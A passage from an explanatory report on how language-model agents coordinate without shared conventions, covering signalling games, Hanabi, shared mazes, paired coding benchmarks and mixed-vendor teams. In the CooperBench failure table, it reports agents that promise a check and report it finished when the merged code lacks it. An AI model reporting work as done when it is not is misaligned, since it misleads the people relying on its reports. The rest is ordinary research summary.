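| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall, which costs 5 | Names the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Guesses right | 10 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Guesses wrong | −10 |
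| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Ends the game | 0.5 |

Suppose that Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability *r*. Signalling is then worth

10*r* − 10(1 − *r*) = 20*r* − 10

This is more than the 5 points for removing the wall only if *r* is above 0.75, so Alice should signal only if more than three in four partners would read the light her way. A stranger who has to guess what the light means is right half the time, so signalling to him earns 0 points on average.

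Bob's threshold is lower because Alice has already left the wall standing when he chooses. Guessing is better than ending the game if 20*r* − 10 is above 0.5, or *r* is above 52.5%. If both players put *r* at 60%, Alice should remove the wall, but Bob should still guess if she signals instead.

### Two models, two natural codes

In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that nothing favoured either code and that removing the wall guaranteed 5 points. It signalled anyway, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so "on" should mean the dog. It did not consider ending the game. Hayler and colleagues call this kind of mistake over-coordination, or relying on a convention that the partner does not share. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with copies of itself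 because it used its code so consistently.

Few of the published games pair models from different developers. The clearest set covers four models, with five games for each combination of Alice and Bob:

| Average score | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Grok 4.5** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **Alice: Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
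| **Alice: DeepSeek V3.2** | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| **Alice: GPT-5.2** | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

We can conclude little from any single cell, because one wrong guess in place of a safe 5 lowers a cell by 3 points. The 60 games between different developers' models averaged 2.9, and the 20 games between copies averaged 4.5. Both averages are below the 5 that always removing the wall would have earned.

The individual results can be calculated from the averages and their standard errors. In the 60 mixed games, Alice removed the wall 45 times and used the light 15 times. Bob read the light correctly in five of those 15 games, or 33%, far below the 75% that would have justified the signal. The sample is small, and repeated games between the same two models are not independent. But an earlier set of games, with ten per pairing and some older models, also produced scores well below 5.

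When playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro consistently signalled using a private code, but the next release, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the safe choice and removed the wall every time.

### Agents that act and agents that write programs

All these players were text agents, which receive the rules, their role and what they have seen so far, and reply with a single action. Hayler and colleagues also tested code agents, which read the rules once and write a program for both roles. Researchers can then pair the Alice half of one program with the Bob half of another. This setup has practical uses because developers already use language models to write control programs for robots.

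A code agent can make the two halves of its program agree, while two copies of a text agent have to reach the same code separately. The difficulty for code agents comes when two programs meet. The table shows average scores in Cat and Dog:

| Model that wrote the program | With its own other half | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
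| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model. Still, the two models whose programs coordinated best with programs from the same model did worst with programs from other models. This is the expected pattern of miscoordination when each agent has a firm habit. Claude and DeepSeek had no firm habit, so even programs from the same model often clashed.

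Most programs chose a code by putting things in order, but they used different orders. Some listed "on" before "off", so "on" meant the cat, since "cat" comes before "dog". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant the cat.

The same thing happened in a ten-round version, where Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the blue or the red lever is correct. A program by Grok followed the order in the prompt, so a square meant blue. One by Gemini sorted the words alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. One by DeepSeek revealed the first lever, then used a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed". Programs by different models averaged 25 points, while revealing the lever every round would have earned 50.

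Another game puts two players at opposite ends of a tunnel whose middle is wide enough for only one. A program written by Claude Opus 4.5 makes the player heading right wait, while one written by GPT-5.2 lets that player go first. Each rule is a sensible way to break the tie, but the two don't match. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait. If they swap ends, both try to enter the middle at once and neither moves.

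Programs from different developers sometimes work together better than two copies of the same program. In a lever game, two players see the same five levers numbered in different orders. They play ten rounds and score a point each time they pull the same lever. One program written by Claude Opus 4.5 starts with lever 1. In each later round, it switches to the lever its partner just pulled if that lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays.

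Suppose two copies of this program begin on different levers. Each sees its partner on a number above 1, so both move and they swap levers. Each now sees its partner on lever 1, so both stay, and they never match. They succeed only if they happen to begin on the same lever, a one-in-five chance, so they should average 2 points. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 with their own other halves and 6.2 with other models' programs. A DeepSeek program that always copies its partner after a mismatch would join Claude's on the third round, because Claude's stays while DeepSeek's moves. Across all five models, programs scored nothing in 38% of games with their own other halves and in 12% of games with other developers' programs.

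### How often copies fail

Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates for text agents in seven of nine games, where failure means a score at or below a threshold they set for each game. But these results come entirely from self-play, with two copies of the same model.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | GPT-5.2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal safely which animal is present | 53% | 9% |
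| Repeated signalling | Build a code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Repeated signalling, scrambled | The same, but Alice cannot see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Use a move to reveal a hidden card | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | The same, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Matrix Game | Pick the same high-paying cell out of many | 34% | 22% |
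| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other in a tunnel | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted Levers | Find a common lever within ten rounds | 2% | 2% |

The failure rates described as "high" vary widely. Grok's 4% failure rate means two failures in 50 plays, and its average score in that game was 96 out of 100. Hayler and colleagues set a strict standard because the games are so simple that a reliable agent should almost never fail. But the Permuted Levers threshold is lenient, because a pair fails only if it never matches in ten rounds. Two players guessing at random would fail just 11% of the time.

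The tunnel result is compatible with the trouble identical agents have dividing roles when they see the same situation, because here one starts on the left and the other on the right. Both can also watch what happens and adjust on the next turn. A finished program can react too, but only in ways its author planned for.

### Changing the words and naming the partner

A player that reasons only from the payoffs should play the same way when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often. Perhaps the code was more clearly arbitrary, since red and blue have no obvious order. But two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point instead, and even more often when the rules were in German.

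In another test, each model was told that its partner was an identical copy of itself. This is useful because a model that always finds the same code natural can rely on a copy to read the light correctly and earn 10 points. GPT-5.2 became bolder, removing the wall about 5% of the time instead of about 75%. But it now turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so the light carried no information. If Bob guesses after such a signal, he is right half the time, and the pair averages about 0.25 points.

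The model may work out the code afresh in each game, starting from the animal it sees, so that "on means cat" seems natural when it sees a cat and "on means dog" when it sees a dog. The two smaller models also took more risks, removing the wall in only about half of the games with a dog, down from over 95% before. Knowing that their partner was a copy made the models more willing to rely on a shared code, even though it didn't tell them what the code was.

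### More reasoning does not reliably help

Many language models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. For three frontier models playing Alice, the share of games in which they removed the wall was:

| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More effort helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. These rates measure how often Alice took the safe option, but not whether she used the light consistently otherwise. A model with a fixed code could signal in every game and still do well with copies of itself, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

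More reasoning effort sometimes lowered smaller models' scores. GPT-5 mini's average score with a copy fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more effort, the smaller models were more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it. But some reasoning does seem necessary. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually chose the best strategy for strangers, removing the wall as Alice and, as Bob, ending the game if they saw only a light. With reasoning switched off, both models made much worse choices. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a far larger model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, turned the light on regardless of the animal.

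Other tests also showed no steady improvement. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, did worse than older models on some tasks in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend. Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B in a matching task. When it reasoned longer, the model often picked the first item on a randomly ordered list.

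### When words help and when they mislead

Tiny Hanabi shows both effects of wording. Each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before replying. Playing B is safe and leads to 8 points. To get 10 every time, the first player has to use A and C as a code for its card.

In the symmetric version, either code works and the payoffs favour neither, so methods such as off-belief learning would play B. The language models' programs mostly used the labels as a focal point, choosing the alphabetical code (A for card 1 and C for card 2), and averaged 9.5 with programs written by other developers' models.

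In the original version, the payoffs allow only the reverse code to reach 10 every time. Some programs found it, but others used an alphabetical code, which the labels made plausible. Programs by different models averaged 6.5, less than they would have scored by always playing B.

Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a different lever has a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the lever with the best payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either choice is reasonable, but two programs that choose different levers get nothing.

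Words helped most in Hint-Guess, the game that off-belief learning plays poorly. One player, the hinter, knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and must point to it by showing one of its own cards. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, the target is 1A, and the hinter holds 2B and 3C. If the target were 2B, the hinter would show 2B, so showing 3C must mean the target is 1A. People readily make this kind of inference.

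Text agents from four developers also coordinated in small tests that mostly paired different models. They succeeded in every game for three of the four kinds of deal, and in 92% of games for the hardest kind. This is the best evidence that models from different developers can coordinate without talking, but it comes from a game where ordinary habits of communication point to one answer.

The models sometimes failed by overcomplicating the task. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the card 1C because the target was 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast sorted both hands, saw that 1C came second in Claude's, and guessed the second card in its own, which was 2A. Code agents regularly overcomplicated the task in similar ways and scored poorly throughout.

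### The tiger and the trampoline

In some games, the rules leave only one good answer, but it is hard to find by trial and error. In one, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice, who stands above, can see which. Alice jumps or stays, and then Bob, who sees only whether she jumps, decides whether to pull the lever. Jumping is worthwhile only if Bob releases a trampoline.

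If Bob never pulls the lever, Alice should never jump. If Alice never jumps, Bob learns nothing from watching her and should not pull the lever. Never jumping and never pulling is therefore an equilibrium, and QMIX and MAPPO usually converged to it in earlier research that Hayler and colleagues cite.

The better plan is for Alice to jump only when she sees a trampoline. Bob can work out that a sensible partner would not jump otherwise, so he pulls the lever. Her jump is a self-explaining deviation, an action that looks like a mistake until the partner sees the reason for it. Programs written by language models from several developers adopted the plan and worked together in cross-play.

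A model that reads the rules can consider changing both players' habits together. Both players can also learn from the rules what the jump must mean, whereas the rules of Cat and Dog give the light no meaning.

### Copies in one-shot games

Copies do considerably better when both simply have to make the same choice. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 tests with 13 models. Each model played a game once, without messages, and knew that the other players were running the same model. The score compares the payoff *a* with three reference points:

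score = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* ≥ *N*

score = (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if *a* < *N*

*O* is the best joint payoff, *W* is the worst, and *N* is the payoff in the worst equilibrium where all players follow the same strategy. In a matching game with two actions, where players get 10 points for a match and 0 for a mismatch, *N* is 5, the average payoff when both players choose by tossing a coin. A pair that matches 90% of the time averages 9 points, so it scores (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8.

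Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games, and Gemini reached the best joint payoff in five of the seven types. The other 11 models were small ones with downloadable weights. They mostly scored above 0 when they had to choose the same action, but several did badly when they had to choose different ones, and three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5. In a two-action game with payoffs of 10 and 0, a score of −0.5 means succeeding a quarter of the time, while tossing a coin would succeed half the time. Two copies of a model would score that low if each picked the same action about 85% of the time.

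Identical agents that see identical situations cannot score above 0 on average when they have to choose differently. If the frontier models averaged above 0, they must have used some difference between the players. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the players' information as symmetric, but they queried the models as player 1 and player 2, and those labels may have been enough of a difference.

Coordination was harder in larger groups. In games with four to six agents in two teams, eight of the 11 small models scored below 0 even when the teams gained by making similar choices. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best, fell from 0.13 with two actions to −0.12 with three. The researchers left the frontier models out of these games because of the cost, so how those models perform in groups is unknown.

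These results are compatible with GPT-5.2's failure to coordinate with its copy in Cat and Dog. In a matching game, both copies answer nearly the same question, so any stable habit is enough for them to match. They answer different questions in Cat and Dog, because Alice must treat a cat and a dog differently and Bob, on the other side of the wall, must work backward through her reasoning.

### What stands out to different models

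Aharon and colleagues gave seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI 28 multiple-choice questions from older experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, shuffling the answer options. They then pooled the answers across developers and measured how often two answers from the pool matched. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

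When asked to match a partner's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever place was listed first. When the prompt asked for the option most unlike the rest, the models chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

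Picking the first item works only if both agents see the list in the same order.

Trying to match did not always help models agree. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People who were trying to match agreed 87% of the time, mostly on money. The models agreed 54% of the time when trying to match and 56% when they simply picked a prize. But in the tests by Ballestero and colleagues, telling different models to match raised agreement between them, so the effect of the instruction depends on the question.

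More context can supply the missing focal point. When choosing among five times of the week without added context, the models split between two answers. When prompted to choose as people from Nottingham would, they agreed on Saturday night about 95% of the time. This worked because the models all had similar associations with weekends, and the prompt led them to use those associations.

### Hanabi with mixed teams

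In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) used a longer test, the card game Hanabi. They had 17 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, play in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced human players.

Most teams consisted of copies of one model, but in one experiment each team had one Grok-3-mini from xAI, and OpenAI's o4-mini filled the other seats. Teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams fell in between. If the models' conventions had clashed, the mixed teams should have scored below both, as mixed teams of self-play agents did in 2020.

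The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the experiment covers one pair of models, and in a team of five, most of the players were still copies of o4-mini. These models may also have had few private conventions that could conflict. Off-belief learning's first level scores almost 21 points without any conventions, so ordinary mistakes probably account for most of the points lost by a team that averages 11 or 15.

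Hayler and colleagues object to two features of the study. The first is its scaffolding. The strongest results came from prompts in which the game software worked out what each card could be, and independent developers would be unlikely to share such a scaffold. This objection does not apply to the mixed teams because they had to keep their own notes, although all the players used the same note-taking format.

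The second objection concerns scoring. As in some earlier tests of language models, Ramesh and colleagues let a team that lost all its lives keep its points instead of scoring zero. A team that plays 15 cards, then misreads a hint and loses its last life, gets 15 points under this lenient rule but would get none under the stricter one. The lenient rule therefore hides the kind of failure that a clash of conventions would cause. It also favours reckless players. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes lost its last life before the deck ran out, while Grok-3-mini consistently protected its lives.

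In Hayler and colleagues' tests on a smaller version of Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks and a single life, most failures came from conventions that only one player assumed. In one game, GPT-5.2 held a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that was useless because the team had already played one. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out the red card, which GPT-5.2 had just drawn. Many human players follow a rule that hints should identify only cards that will be useful. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following this rule, concluded that both cards were playable and played the older one. This was the yellow 1, so the team lost its only life and scored zero.

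The prompt can also change how a model plays. In the larger study, o4-mini with a minimal prompt discarded only when it had no hints left, but it discarded more often when the prompt included strategy advice and deductions. Two developers could therefore build agents on the same model that play differently.

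## Language models that can talk to each other

The models in the previous section had to guess what a light meant because they could not ask. When agents can talk, asking helps only if both understand the answer the same way. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on a task where they had to work out a shared way of describing things as they worked.

### A maze that neither agent sees in full

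Each maze was a grid of 6 by 6 cells, about 30% of them walls, with a shortest route of 7 to 9 steps. The researchers gave each agent a map with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could exchange up to 50 messages, and a move counted as soon as both agreed to it. The researchers didn't tell the agents how to name cells, whether to share their maps or who should propose moves.

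Another model, GPT-4.1, read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. A program then tried many ways of reading the coordinates and kept the most favourable. The score was

score = (*a* − *b*)/*a*

where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the distance that remained at the end. On an 8-step maze, a pair that stopped 2 steps short scored 0.75.

Two solo tests served as controls. In one, a single agent saw the whole maze, and about half the models solved nearly every maze. In the other, a single agent received both half-maps, and about a third of the models did significantly worse. When each half-map went to a separate copy of the same model, nearly all the models did worse than they had alone. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of mazes. This drop is the "collaboration gap" of the title. Differences between developers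 cannot explain it, because both agents were the same model.

The solo and joint tests were not perfectly matched, because a solo agent could review its whole route before submitting it, but a pair could not take back a move. The prompt also told the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged careful explanations. Still, two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.99, and their few recorded failures came from the scoring program. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the strongest current models may have no gap on mazes this small.

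### Missing common ground

Psychologists use "grounding" for the way people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. One pair of Grok-3 copies failed at this. The first agent named cells by row and then column, without saying so, and the second read the column first. The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in both systems, so agreeing on them didn't reveal the mismatch. The first agent's map showed an open path at (1, 2). The second agent read this as column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall.

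Either order works if both agents use it, so this is miscoordination in the narrow sense, like the mismatch between lists and dictionaries. The agents could have agreed on an order in a few words, but neither noticed that they were using different ones. The first agent also made an ordinary mistake by describing a cell as open when that cell was hidden on its map.

Stronger models tended to prevent such mix-ups in their first message. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, stating where the start was, and asking for the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but not how it would name positions.

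To measure the effect, the researchers had language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Each agent earned one point for agreeing on the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned up to two more for merging the maps early. Dividing the total by 8 gave a grounding score between 0 and 1, which correlated at 0.69 with success across the pairings.

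Planning seems to account for part of this link. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for pairs that went step by step, but planning ahead did not help without grounding. The analysis adjusted for the fact that stronger models are better at mazes, but some other difference between the models could still explain part of the correlation.

### Who speaks first

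When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. The second agent tended to imitate the first. After a vague opening from GPT-4.1-mini, o3 still proposed a coordinate system but no longer tried to establish the whole map. The order of speaking mattered even though both models come from OpenAI.

It also matters between developers. The next table shows average scores for four models from four companies:

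| | Second: Grok-3-mini | Second: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second: Claude Sonnet 4 | Second: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First: Grok-3-mini** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| **First: Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| **First: Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| **First: GPT-4.1** | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The four pairs of copies average 0.67, and the twelve mixed pairings average 0.74. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for much of the difference. Without it, copies average 0.74 and mixed pairings average 0.75. These models therefore worked about as well with other developers' models as with copies of themselves.

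A mixed pair usually scored no higher than its stronger model did with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, but only when its partner opened the conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it averaged 0.86, compared with 0.76 for two Geminis and 0.48 for two Claudes. It also beat both same-model scores with GPT-4.1, though the margins are within the statistical uncertainty. Two Claudes scored low partly because the scoring program could not handle them splitting up to explore separately, which they sometimes did. They also got stuck confirming moves they had already agreed on.

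Two weak models could do worse together than with copies of themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.36 with a copy and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39, but together they averaged 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which model went first. The mixed pair reached the goal in slightly more mazes (10% or 7%, compared with 4% and 1% for the copies) but did worse in the rest.

After adjusting for the models' strength and developer, the odds of a disagreement (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) were 0.60 times as high between copies as between different models. If different models disagreed in half their conversations, copies would disagree in about 38%. For two different models from the same developer, the ratio was 0.83, which was not statistically significant.

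The share of disagreements that were about coordinates or strategy, instead of facts such as where a wall was, was almost the same in mixed pairs as in pairs of the same model. This suggests that clashing conventions were not the main trouble in mixed pairs, because they should have made that share larger. The models that labelled the conversations agreed only moderately on this distinction, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

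### Relay inference

The order effect suggested a remedy that takes little compute. In what the researchers call relay inference, a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one then takes its place. They let o3 talk to a weak model for two, four, six or eight turns before a second copy of the weak model replaced o3.

A single opening message from o3 substantially raised scores for two copies of GPT-4.1-mini and for two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When it wrote the message, o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have told them the route. This experiment, called relay inference, gives better evidence than the grounding scores because the researchers changed the opening themselves. But o3's message contained a coordinate system, map information and next steps, so we can't tell how much each part helped.

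The reverse order, in which two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them, worked less well. The longer the weak models had been talking, the more trouble o3 had rescuing the conversation. This resembles the earlier case of two agents that have settled on slow lists, where a better convention is available but both agents have to switch to it.

### Coding agents as teammates

Two coding agents can fail because one lacks the skill for its own job, because they don't exchange the necessary information, or because they rely on different conventions. A study needs a separate control for each cause. Researchers can check skill by giving both jobs to one agent, and communication by supplying the information the agents should have exchanged. To test whether developers' conventions are the cause, they need to compare pairs of agents from different developers with pairs of copies of the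 same agent.

*CooperBench* contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. They work in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and test both features. Agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

A later version, published as *CooperBench* at a conference in October 2026, adds two stronger controls. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when working together, so lack of coding skill cannot explain those failures. Pairs of human programmers solved nine tasks out of ten under the same constraints, while the agents solved three, so dividing the work doesn't make the tasks impractical.

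The original study also tested agents without messages. Their success rates were not significantly different, even though agents that could communicate spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, where both agents change the same lines. When an agent's first message contained a plan, conflicts occurred in 29% of runs, compared with 52% otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but still failed because the agents never discussed which parameter values to use.

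The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but works as if the partner's code will not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check and reports it finished, but the merged code lacks it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

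In the largest group, the partner had clearly announced its work, so more messages alone would not have helped. The researchers suspect that training makes models reluctant to rely on claims they can't check, but an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on such claims. The scheme has no separate category for clashing conventions, which could explain some cases in any of the three groups.

Newer models still have the problem. Mediratta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 with 85 of the paired requests described earlier. The figures are the share of pairs in which the final code satisfied both requests:

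| Arrangement | Requests that compete for the same code | Requests that need a common interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, neither aware of the other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that know about each other but cannot talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with instructions to reconcile each change | 22% | 71% |
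| Two agents that can talk and know each other's request | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents in turn, the second starting from the first's code | 54% | 77% |

Splitting the competing requests between unaware agents lowered success by 46 percentage points. Letting the agents send messages recovered 4 points, and letting them send messages and see each other's requests recovered 40. When the requests needed a common interface, splitting them lowered success by 29 points. Messages alone recovered 6 of those points, and messages with both requests visible recovered 26. Most of the lost success therefore depended on information the agents could have sent each other. However, an agent that knows both requests can also do both jobs itself, so the improvement does not come only from better communication.

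Other checks also suggest that the agents didn't fail for lack of skill. When the researchers gave each agent the tests for its own competing request, pairs succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests. In 58% of the failures with competing requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two pieces of code worked. When the requests needed a common interface, the code merged without a conflict in 53% of failures, but the two halves disagreed about a name, a function's inputs and outputs, or the shape of the data. This is the same kind of mismatch as the one between lists and dictionaries, but here both agents ran the same model.

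Agents sometimes agreed on a correct joint design and still failed. In some runs they formatted the same code differently, which caused merge conflicts. In others, each agent waited for the other to merge the code. Messages also arrived late or went unread. The messages that rescued most of the Django runs described finished work. Xia and colleagues left open whether messages about plans or unfinished work would help as much. These results suggest that such messages help much less when agents have to decide for themselves what to send.

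Larger teams did worse. In a small *CooperBench* experiment, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents carry out tasks in a simulated physical environment, average success fell less, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

### Teams from one developer and from several

In these coding experiments, both agents ran the same model, so the results don't show what happens when Claude and Codex work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison in a long practical task. The researchers put teams of three agents in a survival game where they gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. An agent can complete some tasks alone, but others require two or three agents to act together or in quick succession. The researchers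 scored the two kinds of task separately.

Individual skill did not guarantee coordination. On the hardest setting, a team of GPT-5.4 agents earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but 4.2% for coordination tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 13.8% for ordinary tasks and 17.5% for coordination tasks. When they could not send messages, their coordination score fell to 5.3%, while their ordinary-task score fell only to 11.6%. Conversation helped in this game, perhaps because the agents could see the joint tasks and used messages to arrange who should act and when.

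Tessera and colleagues then compared six mixed teams with the average score of the same models when each was teamed with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Three teams combined models from different developers and lost 2.9, 2.2 and 3.0 points. The other three used only Google models and lost 1.3, 6.9 and 3.3 points. Combining developers therefore did not visibly lower coordination further, though six teams are too few to rule out such an effect. The two largest losses came from the same three Google models in different roles, so changing the roles alone shifted the result by 3.6 points.

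Unequal skill could produce these losses even if the models had identical conventions. Suppose a strong agent does its part correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 50%, independently of each other:

| Pair | Success if both must do their part | Success if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong agents | 81% | 99% |
| Two weak agents | 25% | 75% |
| Average of the two pairs above | 53% | 87% |
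| One strong and one weak agent | 45% | 95% |

The mixed pair is 8 points below the average when both agents must succeed and 8 points above it when one is enough. If the agents succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, the difference is (*p* − *q*)²/2 in each case. The mixed teams likewise scored lower on coordination tasks, which need several agents, and gained an average of 1.1 points on ordinary tasks, which any one agent can complete for the team. To detect a real clash of conventions, a study would have to combine models of equal skill or adjust for the difference in skill.

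The same arithmetic helps explain why mixing models often works well when a team needs only one good answer. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which three models discussed a case as doctors while a fourth supervised and produced the final list of diagnoses. A team of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models ranked the correct rare disease first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best team of copies of one model and 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone. On a second set of 165 difficult cases, the mixed team led the best team of copies by one case.

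All the teams used the same procedure and supervisor, so the study isolates the effect of mixing models fairly well. But the doctors' answers did not have to fit together, because the supervisor could pick out a correct diagnosis that only one of them had suggested. On one set of 40 rare-disease cases, the mixed team's ten suggestions included the right disease in nine cases that the best single model had missed, and the team missed none that the single model had found. The result shows the value of pooling different knowledge, but it does not test whether the models can coordinate or have compatible conventions.

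The benefit of mixing different models depends on how the team chooses its answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a diverse team did far better than a team of copies when a judge selected the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting, where two wrong members can outvote a correct one. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixture of models beat the best single model by up to 14 percentage points on logic questions. But *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of different frontier models did not fully use their best member's expertise when they had to organise themselves.

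A clearer test of Claude with Codex would give mixed pairs coding tasks whose two halves must fit together, and compare their results with those of two Claudes and two Codexes. *CooperBench* already allows for this. Its 652 tasks would become 1,304 for a mixed pair, because either model can take either feature.

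## What developers could agree on in advance

Developers could prevent some coordination failures by agreeing on something before their agents meet. Other-play asks a lot of them, because every company would have to train its models by the same method. Smaller agreements may be more realistic, and they differ in what the companies would have to share:

| Agreement | What developers share | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
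|---|---|---|---|
| Written principle | A few sentences for the prompt | Whether to rely on an arbitrary convention | Which convention to use when the task needs one |
| Message protocol | A format for messages | How agents find each other and exchange data | What the data mean |
| Specific rule or vocabulary | The rule itself | The cases it covers | Cases nobody foresaw |
| Joint testing | Access to working agents | Where agents clash | How to stop them clashing |

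### A written principle

Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text of general advice that every developer would add to its agents' instructions. Under their hand-written version, an agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent should check whether a different signalling convention would work just as well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. If either answer is yes, it should choose a different action.

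In Cat and Dog, removing the wall passes this check, but "light on means cat" fails because "light on means dog" would work equally well. Hayler and colleagues gave the text to Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 and ran each of the 16 pairings five times. Every game ended with the safe score of 5, while pairs of different models had averaged 2.9 without the text. For code agents, the average score when paired with other developers' programs rose from −0.5 to 4.5.

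Giving examples worked less well than stating the principle. When the prompt instead showed good play in three other games, pairs of different models averaged 4.8, but some still gambled on the light. Grok as Alice and Gemini as Bob averaged −1.

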